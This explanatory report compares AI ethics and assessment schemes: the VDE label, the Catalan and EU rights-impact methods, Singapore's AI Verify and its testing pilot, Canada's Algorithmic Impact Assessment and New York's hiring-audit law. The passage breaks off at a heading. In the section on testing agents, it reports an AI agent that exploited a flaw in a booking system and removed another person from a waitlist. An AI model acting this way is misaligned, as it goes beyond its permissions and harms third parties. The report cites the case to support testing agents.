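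### A grade without a pass mark

Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't set a minimum level for any grade. They intend the label to describe a product independently of the risk it poses, and leave companies, users and public authorities to decide what is good enough.

This follows from the 2020 report, which separates the description of a system from the assessment of its use. The same recommendation software could suggest clothes to one person and medical treatment to another. A program that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend would have the same grades in a parole hearing as in planning support after release, even though a mistake in the hearing could keep someone in prison. The group proposes a chart for deciding how good the grades must be. One axis shows how much harm the system could do, and the other shows how far people depend on its decision, for instance because they can't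 challenge it or switch to another service. The chart has five classes, from uses that need no ethics rating to uses for which regulators should ban AI.

The group gives the example of a rule that systems in one of the middle classes must have at least a B for every value. This threshold is clear and would work reasonably well if grades were based on minimum requirements. If they were based on averages, the bank's loan system would pass on transparency without giving applicants any explanations, and a system with no record of where its data came from could also pass.

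A bank or regulator would do better to set minimum grades for the indicators it cares about, such as at least a B on T1.1. The specification lets users set their own requirements like this, but they would have to see the grades for all the indicators, not only the five letters on the label. The individual grades are probably the most useful part of the scheme.

The grades could also help companies that buy AI from a supplier. The Norwegian marketplace in the ALTAI study couldn't answer questions about how its recommender worked. Under the specification, a supplier can prove the grades for a component, and a company that builds the component into a product can use those grades without checking them again. How useful this is depends on who checked the grades the first time, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't assign that task to anyone. The 2020 group left open whether a manufacturer's own claim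 would be enough.

The project group also hoped that the label would demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. A grade can't do that by itself without a minimum level, because a regulator who sees a C for reliability can't tell whether a C is enough to comply.

### Rating each right separately

Two European methods avoid the problem by separately rating an AI system's possible effects on each fundamental right, such as privacy, health and freedom from discrimination. The AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out this kind of assessment. These methods rate the harm that a particular use could do to particular people, while the VDE label describes a product wherever someone uses it.

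The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented one of the methods in January 2025 and released it as free software in October 2026. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) explains that an organisation enters a description of its system and selects the rights the system could affect. The organisation gives four risk ratings for each right, lists measures to reduce the risk and then rates the risk that remains.

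DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers that developed the method, has also published a form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, with tables for combining the ratings. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with people's exposure to it, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. Likelihood and severity together determine the overall risk to that right.

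Unlike calculating a result, looking it up in a table doesn't require equal steps between levels. A table with four levels on each side has 16 cells, and its designers choose the result for each. They could decide that a very severe harm always counts as at least a high risk, even if it is unlikely, whereas in an average the low likelihood would lower the result. The AI Ethics Impact Group had a similar objection to multiplying damage by probability, as the Digital Cooperation Organization does. By that method, going out without an umbrella before a storm could be as great a risk as a nuclear accident, which is catastrophic but much less likely.

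The European Commission's research department published the other method in May 2026 for applicants for EU research funding and the experts who review their projects. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, provides a questionnaire for each group, examples of how AI can affect rights, and a worked case. The note "does not constitute official EU guidance". It may still influence projects, because reviewers who follow its checklist must ask for an assessment if a proposal doesn't include one, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Applicants rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, without giving numerical scores or averaging the ratings across rights.

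The two methods resemble each other because Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote the Commission's note and led the Catalan working group. In APDCAT's *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, an interview about the Catalan model, he explained that the scale has four levels because people tend to put everything in the middle if there are three or five. He added that the wording is descriptive rather than mathematical because this is typical in the field of fundamental rights. An even number of levels removes the middle option, but a cautious assessor can still choose "moderate" every time.

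A better argument for keeping the rights separate is that an average lets low risks to some rights offset a high risk to another. Suppose a hiring tool poses a very high risk of discrimination and a low risk to two other rights. If low counted as 0 and very high as 3, the average would be 1, or moderate. But an applicant whom the tool rejects because of her ethnic origin gains nothing from the careful protection of her data. The law sometimes allows limits on one right for the sake of another, but somebody has to justify each limit, and an average provides no justification.

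A tool can keep rights separate and still use numbers. MediaLaws' *FRIAct*, another tool for assessing AI, calculates a score for each right from the severity and probability of harm. The scores may suggest more precision than the underlying judgements have, but a serious risk to one right remains visible. It seems more important to avoid averaging across rights than to avoid numbers.

Some rights may also get little attention. Mantelero warns in his note that when organisations use a data protection assessment to cover other rights as well, they mostly think in terms of data protection. Microsoft's researchers had a similar worry about adding fairness questions to a privacy review. The Catalan network's template combines both kinds of assessment in 64 pages, and the last five are specifically about fundamental rights. That is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted a short method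 and some of the earlier pages serve both assessments. A tired team might still give those five pages too little attention.

The main attraction of a label is that buyers can use it to rank products, which is harder with separate ratings. Separate ratings also depend heavily on the assessor. Mantelero told APDCAT that the result will always depend on the skill and judgement of the expert applying the model, and that there are currently very few such experts. The Catalan group tried the model on four real cases, in education, social benefits, hiring and biomedical research, and he considers these a success. The cases are evidence that organisations can complete the assessment. To find out whether the ratings are reliable, two teams would have to assess the same system independently, as the researchers did with ALTAI.

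The VDE indicators could help with this, because it is easier to agree on whether a datasheet exists than on whether a risk is high or very high. A bank assessing its loan system could use the grade for T1.1 as evidence about the risk of discrimination. With a G, the bank would know that it couldn't trace the system's training data, and good grades elsewhere wouldn't hide this.

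## Singapore's AI Verify: documented processes and software tests

AI Verify is a voluntary framework from Singapore that combines a checklist with software for testing the AI system. The software can run a hiring tool on hundreds of applications and count how often it wrongly rejects women and men, whereas the VDE grades for such a tool depend mostly on its maker's documents. Most of AI Verify still consists of document checks, and it has no pass mark.

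Singapore's privacy regulator and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify in May 2022 as a trial version for companies to comment on. They developed it in consultation with firms such as Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, according to *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a web page by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. The software became open source in June 2023, and in May 2025 a new version of the framework extended it to cover generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators.

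### From a principle to a document

The current text, also called *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), is by IMDA and the foundation. It divides each of eleven principles into outcomes, the results a company should aim for. Each outcome has one or more processes, the steps for achieving it, and each process has a description of the evidence that would confirm it. The team ticks Yes, No or N/A for each process and adds an explanation "if necessary". A developer can complete the checklist as a self-assessment, or an outside auditor can use it to check a client.

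Fairness has eleven outcomes with one process each. "Traditional" AI here means models that predict a number or sort cases into categories.

| | Outcome | Process | Evidence | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Measure how fair the predictions are | Choose a fairness metric and compare error rates between groups | Results from testing software | Traditional |
| 7.2 | Test for harm to individuals or groups | Run benchmarks, try to provoke harmful output, and find people to judge the scores | Results from testing software | Generative |
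| 7.3 | Assess fairness to individuals | Check whether the result changes if, say, the person's sex changes | Document showing the assessment | Traditional |
| 7.4 | Test for bias throughout the system's life | Monitor changes in the fairness metric | Document showing that such tests exist | Both |
| 7.5 | Choose metrics that suit the system's purpose | Consider using a decision tree to choose | Document showing how the team chose | Traditional |
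| 7.6 | Define sensitive features | Identify features such as race, and the privileged and unprivileged groups | Document listing them | Traditional |
| 7.7 | Same wording as 7.6 | Where feasible, consult affected communities on what fairness means | Record of the consultations | Traditional |
| 7.8 | Have a way to check that the training data represents the users | Test how well the data represents each group, and get more data if a group is severely underrepresented | Document showing a strategy or procedures | Both |
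| 7.9 | Have a way to flag bias | After launch, monitor for actual harm and for breaches of fairness thresholds | Document showing the monitoring and feedback from people affected | Both |
| 7.10 | Have mechanisms that ensure fairness | Keep monitoring metrics on the latest data | Document showing the monitoring | Both |
| 7.11 | Address bias from unrepresentative data | Where possible, rebalance the data, for example by adding cases from minorities | Document showing what the team did | Both |

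The evidence is sometimes less demanding than the process. Suppose only 5% of the applications used to train a hiring tool came from women. Under 7.8, the team should collect more data or resample what it has, but the evidence is a strategy or set of procedures for checking the data. A team with a written procedure and no extra data could tick Yes. Auditors might disagree about whether to accept that answer, because the document exists but the team didn't finish the process.

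Process 7.9 requires the team to monitor breaches of a fairness threshold, but none of the other ten processes explicitly requires anyone to set one.

Five of the eleven processes apply only to traditional AI. A company that screens applicants with a language model therefore doesn't have to identify sensitive features or consult affected communities, even though applicants have as much at stake as with an older kind of model. Process 7.1 may be left out because its error rates are hard to calculate for free text, but that doesn't explain why the consultation is left out too.

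### Principles with a software test

The framework has 112 processes. 107 are process checks, for which the evidence is a document. The other five are technical tests, for which the evidence is a result from testing software. The technical tests cover four principles.

| Principle | Traditional AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Error rates for each group | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke output that harms people or groups |
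| Robustness | Accuracy with and without altered data | Benchmark results with and without altered prompts |
| Explainability | Contribution of each input to the predictions | Documents only |
| Safety | Documents only | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful output |

AI Verify assesses the other seven principles through documents alone. These are transparency, reproducibility, security, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. Software tests therefore cover only three of the eleven principles for a system of either type.

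Some of the documents must describe tests. To test reproducibility, a team gives the system the same input several times and checks whether the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. This is a measurement, but the company sets the limits and decides how to run the test.

### What the tests compute

For traditional AI, the team loads the model into the AI Verify software as a file, along with test data. A company that rents its AI from a supplier may not have this file. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the software works with tables and images. It treats the model as a black box. For language models, the foundation offers separate software called Project Moonshot.

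To test fairness, the software compares the model's predictions with the correct answers in the test data, separately for each group. Suppose a team tests its hiring tool on 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group is qualified.

| Error | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom the tool rejects (false negative rate) | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 15 points |
| Unqualified applicants whom it accepts (false positive rate) | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 points |
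| Accepted applicants who are unqualified (false discovery rate) | 10 of 90 | 10 of 75 | About 2 points |

These figures describe the same tool and the same applicants. Under 7.1, the system's owner chooses the metric, so an owner who picked the false positive rate could truthfully report no gap, although qualified women are much more likely than qualified men to be rejected. The document required under 7.5 gives some protection, because an auditor can ask why the team chose that metric.

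Like Rolls-Royce's automated test, this one also misses any bias built into the correct answers themselves.

**Robustness.** The software measures how much the model's accuracy drops when ordinary test data is altered. For tables, an algorithm searches for small changes that make the model give a wrong answer. For images, the software applies effects such as blurring. A similar test with darker photographs could have revealed that the factory's crack detector in the Rolls-Royce example depended on a bright lamp. For generative AI, testers add typing errors to the prompts or replace words with synonyms. The drop depends on how heavily the tester alters the data, so two robustness figures are comparable only if the alterations were the same.

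**Explainability.** The main method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it, in this case the model's inputs. Suppose the hiring tool gives an average applicant 40 points. Long experience alone would raise the score to 60, a degree alone would raise it to 50, and both together would raise it to 80. Experience adds 20 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The degree adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15, and the two values add up to the full 40-point increase.

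With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order, or estimates that average. The software then shows the average values for the whole data set in a bar chart. If the applicant's postcode had the longest bar, a reader would know that the tool relied heavily on where people live, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The chart wouldn't explain any individual rejection, and it includes no limit on how much a postcode may count.

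The fairness test for generative AI instead looks for harmful output, such as insults aimed at an ethnic group, and doesn't require the team to compare how the system treats different groups. A language model that ranked women below equally qualified men could still score well if its wording was inoffensive.

### Assessment without a pass mark

In an early flyer, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, the foundation said that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". It presented the software as a way to verify "claimed performance". The aim is transparency. The company describes its system, and the tests check whether the description is accurate.

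In a later report on testing, *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the foundation gave a more practical reason for avoiding a single standard. How much error people can tolerate depends on the use, and it is lower for a clinical application than for a customer service chatbot. The current framework leaves the decision about generative AI test scores to "relevant stakeholders", such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, who would all normally work for the company.

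Not setting one threshold for every system is reasonable, but the framework could require each company to state its own before running the test, as Microsoft's fairness checklist does. This would fit the aim of verifying claims, which is difficult if the company hasn't made a specific claim beforehand.

A finished report shows what numbers the software produced for a particular model, data set and metric. Someone with the same model and data could repeat the test. For the process checks, the report shows that the company says it has the documents or, if an auditor did the checks, that the auditor accepted them. It doesn't show whether the numbers are good enough or whether another metric would have given a worse result.

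Comparing two companies' reports is harder still, because users can design their own. In *How It Works*, the foundation describes a blank canvas where users place the charts they want, so a company could leave out the fairness chart. The charts they choose determine which tests they need to run. The foundation also supplies templates, and the one for models that sort cases into categories requires fairness, robustness and explainability tests. A reader should therefore first check whether each company used the template.

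### The 2025 pilot and the choice of tests

In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how companies test generative AI. It paired 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's email generator. Each tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application and test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The pilot did not include process checks.

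The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how people tested the applications but not how well the applications performed.

Choosing what to test was difficult. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives three reasons. Published lists of AI risks are long and keep changing, and even experts can struggle to tell which risks apply. Many of the applications do work that nobody had tried to automate before, so there were few precedents for judging whether a result was good or bad. A good summary is also harder to define than a correct number.

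The participants narrowed the choice in two ways. Some, including the bank Standard Chartered and its tester PwC, began with a full list of risks and rated how much each mattered. Others, including Changi Airport's testers, began with what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected. The second way is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices later.

Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, cited for 15 applications in the AI Verify Foundation's count. Unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules were each a concern for nine, and unfair bias for five. Many of the applications summarise or search documents, so the emphasis on accuracy makes sense. An assessor who gave all eleven of AI Verify's principles equal attention would have spent much of the time on matters these organisations considered less urgent.

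Even after a team had chosen a risk to test, its metric could be misleading. Testers often measure "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports everything in a summary or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a summary says a patient smokes and the medical report doesn't mention smoking, the summary fails by the first definition and passes by the second. A general score for summaries may also give every fact the same weight, although getting the number of polyps wrong could make a summary of a colonoscopy report useless.

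Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. With 300 cases, a tester has about a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 uses, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. A 99.99% chance of seeing the rarer failure would require about 92,000 prompts. In the pilot report, a contributor from Guardrails AI, another testing firm, estimated that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many gives only about a 63% chance.

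Some testers looked at intermediate steps as well as the final output. For the hospital's tool, the testing firm Softserve checked whether the AI had extracted the right facts from the reports, and then whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. If the recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see where the mistake had happened.

This matters even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test of only the final result might have recorded a successful booking. IMDA's guide to testing agents, published in October 2026, therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reads and whether it stays within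 its permissions.

### Accrediting the testers

Companies that want an outside test have to find a competent tester. When the foundation announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026, it said that qualified AI testing firms were in short supply and that there was no clear definition of one, according to EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency. Buyers without testing expertise had little basis for choosing a firm.

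The foundation checks a firm's technical skills against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October 2026, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which had taken part in the pilot. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing.

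The scheme certifies testers, and the foundation warns in *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that this doesn't guarantee that the systems they test are safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time, so it doesn't apply to later updates. The customer is still responsible for deciding which risks to accept. The criteria published before the launch don't mention conflicts of interest, although a testing firm may hope for more work from the company it is assessing.

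Accreditation also doesn't show that two firms would reach the same result. Participants in the pilot wanted this consistency, which the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* sums up as "same system, two testers = same outcome". The pilot didn't test for it. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but one attacked it with hostile prompts while the other simulated a wide range of customers. Since four ALTAI charts for one recommender conflicted, it would be useful to have two accredited firms test the same application independently.

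Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would address part of this problem. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes it as a standard method for benchmarking generative AI and trying to provoke failures, so that results are easier to reproduce and compare.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Organisations that meet it can be certified by an outside body, but AI Verify doesn't offer certification. The AI Verify Foundation has published a table that matches the standard's controls (the measures an organisation should have in place) with AI Verify's process checks. According to the foundation's *Resource Library*, companies can use AI Verify to show that they are in line with the standard "without onerous cost".

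The two fit together fairly well because many of AI Verify's process checks concern the organisation more than the system. They cover whether staff are trained in AI risks, who is responsible for what, and whether there is a plan for handling incidents. A company can use the same documents on these matters for both purposes. But the table covers only the process checks, not the five software tests, which reveal the most about how a particular system behaves.

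UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, classifies ISO/IEC 42001 certification as management system certification. Suppose a certified bank uses two AI models to assess loans. Among creditworthy applicants, the first model's rejection rate is 2 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the second model's is 15 points higher. The bank's single certificate doesn't show this difference. It gives customers some reason to expect that the bank has assigned people to look for such problems and has a procedure for dealing with them, though that procedure might allow the bank to keep using the second model.

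Companies can easily overstate what a certificate shows. When Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore firm that sells carbon-accounting software with AI features, announced its certificate, its chief operating officer called it a promise that the AI behind its products "is governed properly, without compromise". A representative of SGS, which issued the certificate, said more cautiously that it showed the company had established a governance framework in line with international standards. Customers who want to know how often the software miscalculates emissions would have to ask for test results.

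## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: scores that trigger duties

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Like ALTAI and Smart Dubai's tool, it is a self-assessment that produces a score, but this score also affects the department's duties. It puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines, for example, whether an official has to make the final decision.

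The assessment is required by the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding policy of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for the government. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments built or bought after April 2020. It covers decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists examples, including deciding who gets a benefit, who may enter Canada and whether to investigate somebody's conduct. The Secretariat, the committee's staff, maintains the assessment questionnaire.

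### Points for risk and mitigation

The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce the risk. The maximum points for each area in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page updated in May 2026. Most of the examples paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

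| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the project face intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm be a trade secret? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, immigration or another listed field? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the department reverse the effects of a decision? |
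| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use personal information? |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Which groups outside the federal government did the team consult? |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | Questions on data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
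2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 of the 77 points, subtract 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise subtract nothing.
4. Turn the result into a percentage of 169. A system with up to 25% is at Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and 76% or more is Level IV.

A system that assesses applications for a disability benefit might have a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, it subtracts 13.5 from the raw score. That leaves 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the department subtracts nothing and the system stays at Level III.

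A single mitigation point can therefore change the level, while a department that goes from 20 points to 60 gets no deduction. The rule gives departments just below the threshold a good reason to add one more safeguard, but offers little incentive to those far below it. Because the deduction is a percentage of the raw score, it is also larger for riskier systems. It removes 13.5 points from a raw score of 90 and 24 points from a score of 160.

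The consultation questions have little effect on the outcome. A department that consults nobody outside the government loses at most 10 points, and the remaining 67 are enough for the deduction. Some of the other mitigation questions cover steps that the directive already requires of every department, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision. Departments may therefore earn some of their mitigation points without giving the people affected any extra protection.

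A score can also fall between bands. For example, 86 is 50.9% of the maximum, which is above Level II but below Level III. The Secretariat's page doesn't include a rounding rule. The VDE specification had a similar ambiguity.

### The duties at each level

The next table summarises the main duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the June 2025 revision. An assistant deputy minister is a senior official in charge of a programme, and the deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

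| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people in plain language that the department uses the system | As Level I | Also direct them to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general account of how the system works | Also give detailed reasons to anyone who is refused a benefit or service, or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
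| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human involvement | The system can decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Training | Basic | Basic | More technical, and repeated | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

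When the disability benefit system drops from Level III to Level II, the department still needs an expert review and must give reasons to people it turns down. But it no longer needs an official to decide each case, and the assistant deputy minister can approve the system without the deputy head. This is a large change for an applicant. The mitigation measures that earned the deduction may be good, but an audit trail mostly helps after a mistake, whereas an official who reads the file might prevent it.

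At every level, including Level I, departments must consult their lawyers, test the data and the model for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Earlier versions of the directive could be more lenient. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists no requirement for training or for approval to operate the system.

None of the four levels prohibits a department from using a system. Level IV requires approval from ministers, who can refuse but don't have to. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, which would set a limit that the questionnaire lacks. One example is inferring people's emotions to make decisions about them without human oversight.

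### Expected impact and ethical conduct

The score ranks systems by how much they could affect people and how complicated they are to manage, not by how well a department behaves. A fair and carefully run system can therefore be rated Level IV. A Level I system that issues minor permits may wrongly refuse twice as many women as men. The Secretariat uses the levels to decide how much protection a project needs, which is a more modest and reasonable purpose than certifying that the project is ethical.

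Even for that purpose, the score has weaknesses. Data has a higher maximum than impact, and some of the data questions are technical, such as whether the system will connect to other IT systems. As with the VDE's averages, a low result in one area can also hide a very high one in another. A system could have the maximum combined score for impact and decision, 60 points, and nothing in the other areas. That would put it at 36%, or Level II, where it could make decisions without direct human involvement. This case is extreme, because a system with such serious effects would almost certainly use personal information and get points for it. But it would need 27 of the other 109 points to be clearly in Level III, so a harmful system that runs on simple data could be placed lower than people would expect.

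Several of the impact questions depend on the department's own judgement. The team rates the possible effect on people's rights or freedoms as little to none, moderate, high or very high, and describes how it chose the rating. It also reports whether it has tested the system on people who differ in characteristics such as age, race and disability. If it found differences, it has to say whether they are "justified", but the assessment, like Microsoft's checklist, sets no limit on their size.

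Missing information can also lower the score. The Secretariat tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because teams get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but it can understate risk. A department that has found that a wrong decision could affect people for years gets a higher risk score than one that never looked into it. Under the VDE specification, missing documentation leads to a worse grade, which gives people more reason to look for the answer.

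The 2025 wording partly deals with this by offering "Unsure" as an answer to some questions, including whether the training data is representative and whether it contains harmful biases. A team that answers "Unsure" must explain why. Readers of the published form can at least see the uncertainty, which ALTAI's charts don't show.

### Who chose the weights

Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two of the officials responsible for the questionnaire. The Secretariat's team decides how many points a question gets by judging its significance relative to the other questions. Using personal data, for instance, adds points. The officials have adjusted the scoring as they added questions.

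This is a sensible way to write a first version, and the government consulted widely while drafting the directive, including with universities, companies and the privacy commissioner's office. But relative significance is a judgement, and neither Kaye's account nor the Secretariat's description of the scoring includes a test of whether systems with higher scores later caused more harm. Neither explains why the deduction is 15% or starts at 80%. With a deduction of 4%, the disability benefit system would have stayed at Level III.

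The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the scoring as an issue to consider in future reviews. One of the fourth review's seven topics was making the questionnaire clearer and more thorough. The proposals under that topic added and reworded questions but included no plan to test the scoring weights.

The rules are public and the software is open source, so outsiders can check the calculation. Teams can fill in the online form as often as they like, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page says the form doesn't store their answers. This openness also lets a team try different answers until it gets the level it wants. Nothing in the published reviews shows that departments do this, but the incentive is stronger than with a voluntary tool because a lower level means less work.

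Peer review is the main protection against a wrong score. Under the 2024 draft, experts examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system. However, according to the Government of Canada's 2025 guide to peer review, the department chooses the experts, who may be paid contractors. Level I systems don't need a review, so a department that mistakenly puts a system at Level I also avoids the review that might have found the mistake.

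### Published assessments

Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. They must publish the final version on the government's open data website. By August 2024, according to Kaye, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The Open Government Portal lists later assessments for the Remote Reporting programme and for facial recognition in passport applications. Another listing includes a model for extending study permits.

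Deshaies told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often completed the early ones, and he thought technical experts without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the task. Departments don't have to work with the Secretariat's team, but he said the results tend to be more robust when they do. The Secretariat has also written a guide to make answers more consistent, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page.

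It is harder to tell whether departments publish on time. The directive requires publication before a system goes into use, but the portal lists only when a department released or changed a record, not when officials began using the system. The public health agency released its record for ArriveCAN, a digital platform, in October 2021 and last modified it in November 2024. Those dates don't show whether the first release was late, or whether the later change was a new assessment or a corrected typing error. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff paper for consultation, covered timing among other topics.

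Publication has still been useful. William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process, told Kaye that the documents for a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme surprised him. The department had included its Gender-based Analysis Plus, which studies how a project affects people by sex, age, ethnic origin and other characteristics. Lawyers had asked for such studies before with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department categorised applicants. These details are more useful to a lawyer than the impact level because a client can use them to challenge a decision.

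### Systems without an assessment

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which lists far more systems than there are assessments. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The difference of almost 400 overstates the number of missing assessments, because the register includes systems still in development, and many of the others have nothing to do with decisions about individuals.

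According to the paper, 86% of the systems are for internal use, mainly to make work more efficient. This doesn't show how many are exempt from assessment. An internal program that summarises meetings needs no assessment, but one that only visa officers see can still affect every applicant. To count the missing assessments, someone would have to find out what role each system plays in a decision.

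That information is often hard to find. Das and colleagues argue that the register describes AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out much of the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using them. They studied the descriptions, not the systems, and didn't calculate how consistently different researchers would have coded the entries, so their reading is partly interpretation. But it matches a practical difficulty, which is that an outsider can't judge whether the directive applies if an entry doesn't explain what an official does with a system's output.

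The directive doesn't cover systems that departments use only for research or testing, or those they built or bought before April 2020, so departments don't have to assess them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new assessment if a department significantly modifies a system built or bought after that date. The 2023 version of the directive also exempted seven offices that report to Parliament, including those of the auditor general and the privacy commissioner. The 2024 draft removed that exemption.

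### The 2025 revision

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The questionnaire has also grown by 21 questions since an earlier version, which had 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so a system once assessed at Level II might be placed at a different level today.

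One aim of the review was to verify that departments comply, so the draft required the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve each assessment before publication. The same official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The overview would partly provide the open data on compliance that outside groups had asked for during the previous review.

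A signature makes it clear whom to hold responsible, which participants in Microsoft's study found lacking. But the assistant deputy minister also runs the programme that would use the system, so this is still self-assessment at a higher rank. The annual overview could show that every department had sent in its summary without showing that anyone had checked one.

Another proposed change, which may be more valuable in the long run, would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which officials overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. After several years, the Secretariat could compare the records with the scores. If Level I systems attracted as many justified complaints per thousand decisions as Level III systems, it would know that the weights were wrong, though it would have to allow for people complaining less when little is at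 stake.

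## New York City's bias audit law: one required statistic

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish how often an automated hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law reduces fairness to one statistic, the impact ratio, which anyone can calculate from four numbers, while Canada's assessment combines the answers to 106 questions. The New York law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

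The city enacted the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

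- An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website.
- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A candidate who objects to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

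The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But employers still hire the auditors. A public commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page warned that auditors would work in an unregulated market and might favour large clients.

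### Calculating the ratio

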